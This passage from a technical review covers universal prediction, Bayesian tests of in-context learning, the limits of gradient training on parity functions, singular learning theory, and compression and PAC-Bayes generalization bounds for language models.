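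To prove this, they use a decoder that turns fair coin flips into instructions that follow the chosen rule. Attaching the decoder to the front of the original machine makes a new machine that runs on fair coin flips, and they show that it is also universal. The skewed mixture is then exactly Solomonoff's mixture for the new machine. But the theorem doesn't cover how well a predictor trained for one machine does on another, and Li and Teng's bound for that case can be extremely large.

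To find a better sampling rule, they discarded the dull outputs and fitted a simple model to the remaining programs. The model samples each instruction based on the previous two. For example, it rarely raises a number and then immediately lowers it, and it outputs symbols about twice as often as the even sampler. The share of interesting sequences rose from 0.02% to 2.5%, which they report as a 137-fold gain. The results in the January 2024 version of the paper don't use the new rule, because the team hadn't had time to retrain the networks on the new samples.

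Grau-Moya and colleagues had no exact predictor to compare the networks with, so they used an upper bound on the ideal mixture's loss. They took the program behind each output, removed redundant instructions and counted log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits for each one left. By the mixture inequality, the ideal mixture's loss can't exceed that total. Every type of network had a lower loss than this bound on average. But the researchers describe the bound as loose, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the mixture.

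Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested these networks on other tasks. Transformers transferred best to a set of 15 algorithmic problems, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, although the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to the sources that CTW handles, where they were compared with a predictor that guesses at even odds. The researchers conclude that program data can train networks "capable of learning universal prediction strategies". The transfer results support a weaker claim, that random programs produce some patterns useful for other tasks.

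### Sequences longer than those in training

CTW works on sequences of any length. Grau-Moya and colleagues took networks trained on 256 symbols and tested them on 1,024. All of them got worse after the 256th symbol on Markov sources, algorithmic problems and program outputs. LSTMs generalized best to the longer sequences. Transformers of every size deteriorated very quickly and often performed ten times worse than the other networks.

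*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* suggests that the likely cause is position encodings, the numbers that mark where each symbol stands in the sequence. Beyond the 256th symbol, they take values that never occurred in training. The Transformer that Genewein and colleagues tested on longer sequences encoded the distance between symbols instead, but it also had trouble past the 256th symbol, where distances start to exceed any in the training data.

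Genewein and colleagues tested an LSTM on a 512-bit sequence in which the coin's bias never changed. Its loss exceeded PTW's by the most around bits 128 and 384. The LSTM had been trained on 256-bit sequences in which the bias was most likely to change at the midpoint, bit 128, and it seems to have kept predicting as if changes were likely at multiples of 128. In tests on sequences of up to 4,096 bits, every network design fell further behind PTW as length increased.

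The theorem about the minimum doesn't cover contexts longer than the training sequences, so none of this contradicts it. But it does mean that a near-perfect match on the training distribution is poor evidence that a network has learned the exact algorithm. A designer who wanted to rely on the match would have to keep the network's inputs within the training support. Enforcing a length limit is easy, but for a model trained on internet text it is hard to say what counts as a task, let alone which inputs lie inside the support.

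### The martingale test on language models

Researchers can test some consequences of Bayesian prediction even for language models, whose ideal mixture is unknown. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one that applies to exchangeable data, such as flips of a single coin, whose joint probability doesn't depend on the order of the observations.

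On such data a Bayesian predictor has the martingale property: given the observations so far, its probability for the next one equals its probability for one any number of steps ahead. Take the two-candidate mixture after 111, when it gives a 1 the probability 17/18. To predict the bit after next, let the mixture generate the next bit itself. With probability 17/18 it generates a 1, and its probability for another 1 rises to 33/34. With probability 1/18 it generates a 0, and the probability falls to 1/2. The average is

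17/18 × 33/34 + 1/18 × 1/2 = 17/18

A bit that the predictor made up contains no information about the source, so it can't shift the prediction on average.

Falck and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model violates the property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it generates that patient's result first or last.

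They gave language models synthetic data and had them generate many continuations. They then checked whether the average drifted along the continuation, and whether the correlation between two generated values depended on how far apart they were. A result passed only if it fell within the range expected from an exact Bayesian model of the same data. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

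| Data | Values observed | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated |

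Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's uncertainty about a coin shrank as it saw more flips. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than it would under Bayesian updating, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to Bayesian behavior. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

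Small errors add up over a long continuation. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. For this reason, Falck and colleagues limited the length of the continuations, made their checks robust to outliers and looked for large deviations.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, and that the violations occur because real networks fall short of that optimum. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it gives no reason to expect any particular language model to be close to Bayesian. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also trained further to follow instructions, a stage that the theorem about log loss doesn't cover. Falck and colleagues think this training may explain why the two models did worse on coin flips than the larger GPT-3.

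Even an exact mixture could also fail the test if some of its sources are not exchangeable. For example, a mixture that includes the source 010101… should, after seeing 0101, favour a 0 next and a 1 after that. Fifty random flips would rule out that source, but a coin whose bias may change later fits the same flips about as well as a steady coin. A mixture learned from internet text could well include sources like the changing coin. The test therefore can't distinguish faulty updating from sound updating of a prior that allows for change. That distinction wouldn't help the drug company, because its patients are exchangeable.

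These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The review, published in May 2026, still cites these results as its evidence that language models deviate from Bayesian prediction.

### Compression as indirect evidence

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a file compressor. The compressed file's length in bits almost exactly equals the predictor's total log loss, so better predictions produce smaller files. Delétang and colleagues used this to test language models on kinds of data the models hadn't been trained on. According to the review, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained only on text, compressed small images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the PNG format. It compressed recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the FLAC format.

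These results show that the model can adapt to unfamiliar data, but they are weak evidence that it does so through anything like Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that successful prediction is compatible with such induction but can't show that it is happening, since any sufficiently general predictor should exploit visible statistical regularities. PNG, for example, uses the similarity between neighbouring pixels without any mixture over programs. Nobody knows the ideal mixture's loss on these images, so 48.0% could be close to it or far above it.

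The raw percentages also leave out the model, which the recipient needs to decompress the file. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data amounted to 1 gigabyte. When Delétang and colleagues counted model size, all the pretrained models with billions of weights did worse than standard compressors.

Much smaller networks can beat standard compressors on the adjusted measure, which includes the network's own size. In 2025, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that networks with up to 20 million weights, or about 40 megabytes at the same precision, could do this on 1 gigabyte of data, but only for the types of data they had trained on. A network trained on text and images compressed new text and images well, but not audio. According to the review, transfer to unfamiliar types of data begins somewhere between 20 million weights and the billions in large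 language models, and the mix of training data may matter too.

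## What gradient training can and cannot find

A trained network can match an ideal predictor only if suitable weights exist and training finds them. Suitable weights usually exist. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) starts from the known result that if a program computes a yes-or-no function of some bits in T steps, a network of size order T² can compute it too, with weights that anyone who already knew the function could set by hand.

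Finding the weights from data is harder. The network in the first section could represent good predictors, but training never reached them because all its weights started at zero. Better starting weights avoid this problem, but no known efficient method always finds the best weights. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1992 proof that finding them is NP-hard, even for a network with two hidden units and data that such a network can label perfectly. Most computer scientists think no efficient algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem. In very large networks, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but most of those predict new cases badly, so the quality of the predictions also depends on which setting training reaches.

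### Emulating any efficient learner

Engineers rarely compute the gradient over the whole record. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it on a small random batch of examples at each step. Abbe and Sandon studied SGD with a batch of one example.

Abbe and Sandon prove that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions from i.i.d. examples, with the number of examples and the running time both polynomial in the input length, then SGD can train a polynomial-size network to almost the same accuracy. The network's starting weights don't depend on which function in the class is the target.

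The proof constructs a network that runs the learning algorithm during training. Some of its starting weights encode a circuit for the algorithm, and others act as memory. Each gradient step updates the memory as the algorithm would after seeing that example. The starting weights are therefore highly specific, unlike the random ones engineers normally use. The network also receives one or two random bits with each example, in case the algorithm needs them.

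The construction tolerates some noise. With n input bits and t examples, each weight can be off by up to 1/(n²t) at every step, which is 10⁻⁸ for 100 bits and 10,000 examples. The same set of starting weights can work for every learning problem that some algorithm solves within a chosen polynomial limit on examples and time.

Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with its emulation. There is even less reason to do so for verification, because the guarantee comes entirely from the emulated algorithm, which would be easier to verify and run directly. But the theorem does imply that any proof that neural networks learn less than other efficient methods has to restrict something, such as the starting weights, the batch size or the precision of the gradient.

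### Why parities defeat averaged gradients

The standard hard case is a parity function, which labels an n-bit input 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random inputs with their labels and has to predict the labels of new inputs.

An algorithm that uses individual examples can solve this problem quickly by Gaussian elimination, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For 40 bits, 50 random examples identify the subset with probability above 99.9%.

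In statistical-query learning, the learner receives averages over the data distribution instead of individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole distribution, accurate to within a fixed tolerance. A gradient over the whole distribution is a list of such averages, one for each weight, and noise or rounding corresponds to the error that the tolerance allows.

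A learner can infer almost nothing about a parity from averages. Suppose the secret subset is bits 1, 2 and 3, and the learner guesses bits 1 and 2. The guess gives the right label whenever bit 3 is 0, which is half the time. Every other wrong guess is also right half the time, so the learner can't tell a guess that misses one bit from a guess that shares no bits with the secret subset.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measure how little the gradient depends on the target. For squared error the argument is short. Write the labels as +1 and −1, the network's output as p(x) and the target as h(x). The gradient is the average of (p(x) − h(x))∇p(x), so the target affects it only through the average of h(x)∇p(x). For any one weight, this is the correlation between h and a fixed function of x. Different parities are uncorrelated with each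 other, so the squares of their correlations with a fixed function have a limited sum, however many parities there are. Dividing that sum among all 2ⁿ targets gives

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ⁿ

where G² is a bound on the average squared length of ∇p(x).

For 40 bits, 2⁻⁴⁰ is about 10⁻¹². The gradient typically varies with the target by the square root of the variance, or about a millionth of G. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic could register a number that small, but sampling noise hides it. The noise in an average of b examples shrinks only as 1/√b, so detecting a difference of a millionth takes around 10¹² examples. There are also about 10¹² possible subsets, so gradient training has no clear advantage over trying them all.

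The bound applies to every architecture, so making the network wider or deeper doesn't help unless G becomes enormous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with a hidden layer of 10n units, enough to represent any parity of n bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n rose, and by about 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The same problem arises with periodic functions of a weighted sum of real-valued inputs.

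Abbe and Sandon prove a matching limit for noisy gradient descent that averages the gradient over all possible examples. If the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10) and n is large enough, no network of polynomial size learns parities of n bits in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights. The result also requires caps on the step size and the size of the derivatives. With 1,000 bits, 2^(n/10) is about 10³⁰, so almost any noise prevents learning. Gaussian elimination would still work with the same noise in the labels.

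SGD with single examples is not subject to this limit, and Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks do learn parities. Abbe and colleagues show that SGD with batches of b examples can still emulate any efficient learner if the gradient is accurate to within about 1/(8b). The emulation estimates the fraction of a batch that begins with certain bits, then rounds to the nearest multiple of 1/b to get the exact value. It adds bits to this prefix, using a new batch each time, until only one example matches, and then recovers the rest of that example. For batches of 1,000, this requires only 13 bits of precision. But if the batch is much larger than the inverse square of the gradient's rounding step, SGD can learn no more than statistical queries can.

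Precision alone therefore doesn't explain why ordinary networks fail on parities. Their starting weights are random, so they don't mark any particular examples for storage. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that SGD from random weights fails, even without noise, on any target whose correlation with random networks is small enough. They have proved that SGD fails on parities if the derivatives of the loss stay bounded and enough noise disturbs both the starting weights and the steps. They have also proved that it fails without added noise, but only for networks that store each weight at limited precision and change few of their weights at each step.

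A parity is easier to learn when it depends on fewer bits. If the learner knows that the subset contains two of 40 bits, there are only 780 candidates, compared with about 138 billion if it contains 20. Abbe and Sandon show that noisy full-batch gradient descent can efficiently learn random parities on k of n bits if and only if k stays fixed as n grows. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* describes this kind of learning more favourably in its subtitle, "SGD Learns Parities Near the Computational Limit".

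Intermediate labels can also remove the difficulty. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of k small images of a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines with a given slope. Networks trained only on the final label made slower progress as k grew, and for large enough k they made none, even with 20,000 training steps. Networks that were also given each line's slope as a label needed only 2,500 steps to learn the task.

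Parities are an awkward failure for a general inductive learner because they are so simple. A program for one only has to list the chosen bits and add them modulo 2, so a Solomonoff inductor would lose at most a few hundred bits before predicting a 40-bit parity well. But the limit applies only to learning through gradients. A network with fixed weights could, in principle, read fifty examples in its input and perform Gaussian elimination on them.

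### Targets that no efficient learner can learn

Some functions from cryptography cannot be learned by elimination or any other efficient method. A pseudorandom function, which is related to the pseudorandom generators described earlier, computes a bit from a secret key and an input. The bit is easy to compute with the key, but without the key no efficient learner can predict new bits much better than chance. A network of moderate size can represent such a function, with the key built into its weights.

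If one-way functions exist, some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned efficiently. Abbe and colleagues point out that no efficient training method could then always find the best weights, since such a method could learn every efficiently computable function. Their emulation theorem is consistent with this because these functions have no efficient learner to emulate.

This rules out a guarantee that covers every efficiently computable target, whatever the architecture or optimiser. It implies very little about weather readings or English text, since nobody designed those sources to hide their regularities. A useful guarantee would have to cover a class of environments that includes such data but excludes ciphers, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition of that class.

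### Simple functions and the space of weights

One hope is that real data mostly have simple explanations and that training favours simple functions. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), a LessWrong post, tries to make part of this idea precise. SLT is singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning on networks, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, which includes Solomonoff induction.

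Bushnaq begins with a learner that gives equal weight to every bit string of a fixed length, read as a program. Suppose the length is 100 bits, and a 20-bit program computes some function and ignores anything written after it. At least 2⁸⁰ of the strings then compute that function, a share of at least 2⁻²⁰. The learner therefore favours functions with short programs, much as Solomonoff's prior does. Limits on running time and memory make the learner computable, and the mixture inequality still holds against every program within those limits.

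Networks have a similar redundancy. If a hidden unit's output weight is close to zero, its input weights can take almost any value with little effect on what the network computes. A function that needs only a few units leaves the other units' input weights free to vary, so it tends to occupy more of the space of possible weights than a function that needs them all.

The theorem that Bushnaq proves concerns a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over a box of weights. Pick any setting w* in the box and a tolerance ε. Let V be the share of the box in which the log loss stays within ε of that of w*, for every possible input and label. After N labels, the learner's expected total log loss is at most

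log₂(1/V) + Nε + the expected total log loss of w*

This is the mixture inequality with volume in place of prior weight. If V is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than w* over 100,000 labels, or 0.011 bits per label. The bound holds for any inputs, so it still applies if they change between training and use. But V may be extremely small, because it includes only weights that agree with w* on every possible input. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate V for a real network.

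The link to Solomonoff induction remains a conjecture in both directions. Bushnaq guesses that induction over time-limited programs does almost as well as Bayesian learning on any network it has the resources to simulate. The converse is that Bayesian learning on a network does almost as well as any time-limited program. This matters more here, but he thinks it is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because his definition of a network includes families of polynomials, which can't simulate a general computer.

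The converse may still hold for recurrent networks, or for Transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for such Transformers, but the unused weights kept interfering with the simulated program. His attempts ended with the program's length multiplied by a factor above 1. A factor of 2, for example, would reduce the effective prior weight of a 20-bit program from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻⁴⁰.

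### When a less accurate model wins

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, measures volume by how fast the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the loss tolerance ε tightens. With one weight w and a loss of w², the weights with a loss below 10⁻⁸ fill an interval of width 0.0002, and with a loss of w⁴ the interval is 100 times as wide. In general, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient (1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴). A lower λ means a broader basin and, in this sense, a simpler solution.

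Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how this can favour the wrong solution. For n examples, the cost that a Bayesian learner assigns to a region of weights is approximately

n × (average log loss of its best solution) + λ log₂ n

The learner assigns more probability to the region with the lower score. The code length of context tree weighting (CTW) includes a comparable term, ½ log₂ m bits for each unknown probability.

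Suppose an accurate solution's loss is 0.01 bits per example lower than a simple solution's, but its λ is 50 higher. After 10,000 examples, the simple solution's total loss on the data is 100 bits higher, but its second term is about 660 bits lower, so it dominates. The accurate solution overtakes it only after about 82,000 examples. These figures ignore smaller terms in the approximation.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases where the accurate solution is the behaviour developers intended and the simple one is a harmful shortcut. Even if the intended behaviour fits the training data best, a learner with too few examples may settle on the shortcut.

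They cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that something similar happens under SGD. In it, Transformers were trained to do linear regression on examples in their input. The networks first approached a solution that generalised, with a lower estimated learning coefficient, and later moved to a more complex one that memorised. This move from simpler to more complex fits the theory, with training steps in place of examples. Here, though, the simpler solution generalised, so a preference for simplicity can help or harm depending on the task.

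### Local search is not Bayesian updating

None of these volume arguments is a theorem about gradient descent. A Bayesian learner compares every setting of the weights at once, while gradient descent follows one path, using only the slope at its current weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not find the weights to which a Bayesian learner would assign the most probability. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* says the theory also assumes that the loss is an analytic function of the weights (a strong form of smoothness) and usually that the data are i.i.d.

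Gradient descent can need far more examples than a Bayesian learner to learn parities. The network that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used would have about 17,000 weights for 40-bit inputs. If a good solution requires each weight to be right to 10 bits of precision, Bushnaq's log₂(1/V) is about 170,000, so a Bayesian learner could guess at even odds on only about that many labels before it had to start predicting well. Gradient descent would need around 10¹² examples just to detect which way to change the weights. However, nobody can run the Bayesian learner on a network of that size, and it isn't clear that it would beat SGD on ordinary tasks.

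People who defend the comparison with Solomonoff induction mostly accept that what training can reach matters as well as volume. They reply that local training steps can still lead to methods that are not local. A person seeing a parity problem for the first time may recognise it as a set of linear equations rather than adjust a guess bit by bit, and a network trained on enough mathematics might do the same. This is a reasonable account of how large systems could get past the parity limit, but it makes their success depend on what else they have learned, which no existing theorem describes.

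A bolder hypothesis, still in dispute in 2026, is that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs built from reusable parts. Its supporters point to trained networks in which researchers have found recognisable algorithms, such as a method for modular addition based on Fourier transforms. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect learned algorithms to be less tidy, often resembling collections of partial programs and heuristics. Finding an algorithm in one network also doesn't show that training would find one for another target, let alone the shortest one.

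## Bounds on a trained network's error

No existing theorem predicts which weights gradient descent will reach on real data. One alternative is to use the data to bound the network's error after training. These bounds don't depend on how the weights were found.

### The compression bound

Start with a network that somebody fixed before seeing any data. Test it on m i.i.d. examples and record the fraction it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the true error exceeds the observed error by t or more is at most

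e^(−2mt²)

The inequality doesn't apply directly to training error, because training picks a network that does well on the training examples. Suppose a million predictors answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. On 20 training questions, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets every answer right. That predictor has a training error of zero but a true error of 1/2.

The solution is to make the inequality hold for every network that training could have picked. There are 2^C descriptions of C bits, so allow each network a failure probability of δ/2^C. These add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δ/2^C and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network with a C-bit description satisfies

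true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

With a million bits, ten million examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.19. Requiring more confidence barely widens it, and the margin is still about 0.19 when δ is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The margin is roughly 0.59√(C/m), so it depends mainly on the number of bits per example. On yes-or-no questions, even a network with no training errors needs a description shorter than 0.72 bits per example for the bound to beat guessing. Memorising random yes-or-no labels takes one bit per example, so memorisation alone can't produce an informative bound.

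One bound can cover networks with descriptions of different lengths if no description is the beginning of another. A network h with a description of C(h) bits gets a failure probability of δ × 2^−C(h), and these probabilities sum to at most δ. The factors 2^−C(h) work like the prior weights in a Bayesian mixture. The researcher must choose the encoding before seeing the data, because otherwise they could give the final network a one-bit description and claim a tiny margin.

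A later section covers machine-checked versions of these theorems.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over networks. The researcher fixes a prior distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. The predictor draws new weights from Q each time it makes a prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible Q satisfies

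average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL × ln 2 + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m))

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, when P is used to predict weights drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one network h, KL is log₂(1/P(h)), the description length of h. The result is then the compression bound with a slightly larger last term.

The proof uses the gap g between a network's true and training error. For any fixed network, the average of e^(2mg²) over possible training sets is at most 2√m. This limit still holds after averaging over P, so the average of e^(2mg²) under P exceeds 2√m/δ on at most a fraction δ of training sets. For any quantity f, the average under Q is at most KL × ln 2 plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Setting f = 2mg² therefore limits the average of g² under Q, which is at least as large as the square of the average gap.

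This form gives a tighter bound for networks that don't need precise weights. Suppose P is uniform between −1 and 1 for one weight, and the network works equally well with any value in an interval of width 0.02. Making Q uniform over that interval adds 6.6 bits to the KL, while storing the weight as an ordinary 32-bit number takes 32. If P is uniform over a box of weights and Q is uniform over a fraction V of its volume, the KL is log₂(1/V), the same volume term as in Bushnaq's theorem. However, the guarantee applies to a predictor that keeps redrawing its weights from Q, whereas people normally run a trained network with fixed weights.

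### First bounds for language models

Older bounds limited the gap between training and test error for every network an architecture could represent. Many used the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Large networks can fit random labels, so these bounds were vacuous for them. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits PAC-Bayes theory with changing this. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed informative bounds for randomised networks with many more weights than training examples. Two years later, Zhou and colleagues used compression to get informative bounds for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

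Language models raise further difficulties. Each token (a word or part of a word) depends on the ones before it, so Lotfi and colleagues treat a whole document as one example. Log loss also has no upper limit, while Hoeffding's inequality needs one. They therefore mix the network's prediction with a uniform one:

(1 − α) × network's probability + α/V

where V is now the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The loss on a token then can't exceed log₂(V/α). With about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the limit is 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to any loss. The margin in the bound is multiplied by the range of possible losses, here about 19 bits.

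The biggest obstacle was description length. Lotfi and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 small architecture from scratch with a method they call SubLoRA. The method starts from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a seed, and it represents the change to each chosen weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. A fixed random projection computes the entries of those thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts only this list, and rounding its entries to a few values shortens the description further.

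The bound on the compressed network's expected loss on new documents was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. But compression made the network much worse. Its loss on validation documents was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally. A loss of 4.35 bits is equivalent to choosing between about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 10.53 bits to choosing between about 1,500. The compressed network often wrote ungrammatical text and was too poor for practical use. For the normally trained network, the bound was 70.76 bits per token, which is vacuous.

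Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for networks with up to 849 million weights and concluded that larger models have better bounds. The evidence for this is thin, because the bounds for the larger networks ranged from 11.95 to 12.10 bits and did not improve steadily with size. However, they had tuned these networks less carefully than the small one.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

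A dataset contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counts tokens can have a much smaller margin. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound without assuming that tokens are independent. For each token, the difference between the network's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text averages zero, whatever that text was. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's result to sums of such differences, so m can be the number of tokens, which is 9 billion for the OpenWebText dataset and 1.2 trillion for the larger Amber dataset.

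With this much data, rounding a trained network's weights is enough compression. The bound for a rounded GPT-2 small was 7.61 bits per token, and the rounded network still wrote fluent text. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, Lotfi and colleagues used public versions rounded to two bits per weight. The bound was 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion weights and 6.14 for the one with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for guessing. (A shorter table in the paper gives 6.39 for the larger model, which seems to be for its chat version.) The corresponding upper bounds on how often the model's most likely token is wrong were about 48% and 56%.

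The larger model has the worse bound because its description is longer. At two bits per weight, its 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, which adds about 20 percentage points to the bound, compared with 6 or 7 for the smaller model. The bounds for the smaller model's two-bit and four-bit versions suggest that rounding to two bits instead of four lowers accuracy by two or three points. People use rounded models like these, but the bounds don't cover the original full-precision models.

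The token-level bound also limits a weaker quantity, the loss the network would have if the source chose the next token again in each context that appeared in the data. It doesn't cover new contexts. If a context allows only one continuation, a network that had memorised it would be right. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts have many plausible continuations, so memorisation wouldn't be enough. They also estimated this quantity for four GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. The correlation adds little evidence, because the sample is so small and larger models tend to do better on both measures.

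The restriction to known contexts matters less in antibody design, where biologists often start from a known sequence and change parts of it. For a network with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

To see whether the text bounds reflected anything beyond word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with Markov chains. These are tables that count how often each token follows a given run of tokens. They trained a separate network for each context length. The bounds are in bits per token:

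| Tokens of context | Bound for rounded GPT-2 small | Bound for Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

With more context, the tables of counts quickly become too long to describe, so their bounds get worse. The network's bounds improve, which is good evidence that it represents the data more compactly. But increasing the context from 4 tokens to 1,024 improves its bound by only 0.3 bits, so the bound guarantees little about long-range prediction.

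Later work tries to keep the bound from worsening as models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a bound that depends on the number of weights per training token, the variance of the loss and how much rounding the weights harms performance. If developers increase the data along with the weights, the first quantity stays roughly constant while the other two fall. *Requential Coding* (2026) gets shorter descriptions by using training data generated by models. With the real data fixed at 2 billion tokens, its bounds improve with model size, even for networks too large for rounding to give an informative bound. However, they cover only student networks, which learn by imitating other networks.

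### Describing only what fine-tuning changed

A description can be much shorter if it only has to cover the changes to an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this idea to a common fine-tuning method in which the model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with 4 billion weights, and trained separate versions for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

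Language models choose tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce both right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues move this randomness outside the model. They add a certain kind of random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights, so the proof of the compression bound can be applied once to the choice of prompts and once to the noise.

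The bound doesn't depend on how training found the weights, so Zhu and colleagues could use a teacher. They trained the teacher with a large update to the base model, then trained a student to imitate it using an update of only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student's update took 3,426 to 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The bound guaranteed an accuracy 6–11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy, but 9–51 points above the base model's.

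In mathematics, for example, the description took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training prompts, which gives a margin of 0.086. Estimating the training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 prompts adds another 0.022.

Unlike the SubLoRA network, these students are good enough to use, although the teacher is more accurate. A more serious concern is whether the theorem applies. Zhu and colleagues treat the base model as fixed in advance, so it adds nothing to the description length, but the theorem requires that the base model not depend on the training prompts. The base model, Qwen3.5, appeared in February 2026 and the datasets date from 2025 or earlier, so its developers may have trained it on some of the same problems. If they did, the proof no longer supports the stated bound. The paper doesn't list this among its limitations. The LLaMA2 bounds avoid the problem because they include the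 description length of the whole model.

### Comparison with a held-out test

A held-out test uses examples that played no part in training. Because the network is fixed before these examples are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With 10,000 fresh examples and 95% confidence, the network's true error exceeds its test error by at most √(ln 20/20,000), or about 0.012. This bound is the same for a network of any size and doesn't require compressing it.

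Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this result for models that answer at random. If they had set aside 4,096 mathematics prompts, their theorem would have given a margin of 0.024, compared with 0.109 from the training data. The theorem would also have applied to the teacher.

Training-set bounds leave all the data available for training, but their margins are largest when examples are scarce, which is when keeping all the data seems most useful. For example, a 20-token prompt for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits to describe, so tuning it on 1,000 examples gives a margin of 0.33. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) proposes more informative priors for this problem. A prior that reduced the description to 60 bits would lower the margin to 0.15, but holding out half the examples would give a margin of 0.055.

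A training-set bound also holds for all networks at once, so researchers can use the same data to choose between them. If they use a held-out test to choose, its guarantee no longer holds unless they widen the margin. The correction is small for a fixed list of candidates (with 1,000 of them, the margin rises from 0.012 to 0.022), but it can be much larger if each new candidate depends on earlier test results.

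These bounds are most useful for learning why a network generalises. An informative bound shows that the network predicts well by using regularities that have a short description. For example, when Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, their bounds got worse, so the original bounds had depended partly on token order. But a held-out test is usually a simpler and more informative way to certify one finished network.

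### Conformal prediction

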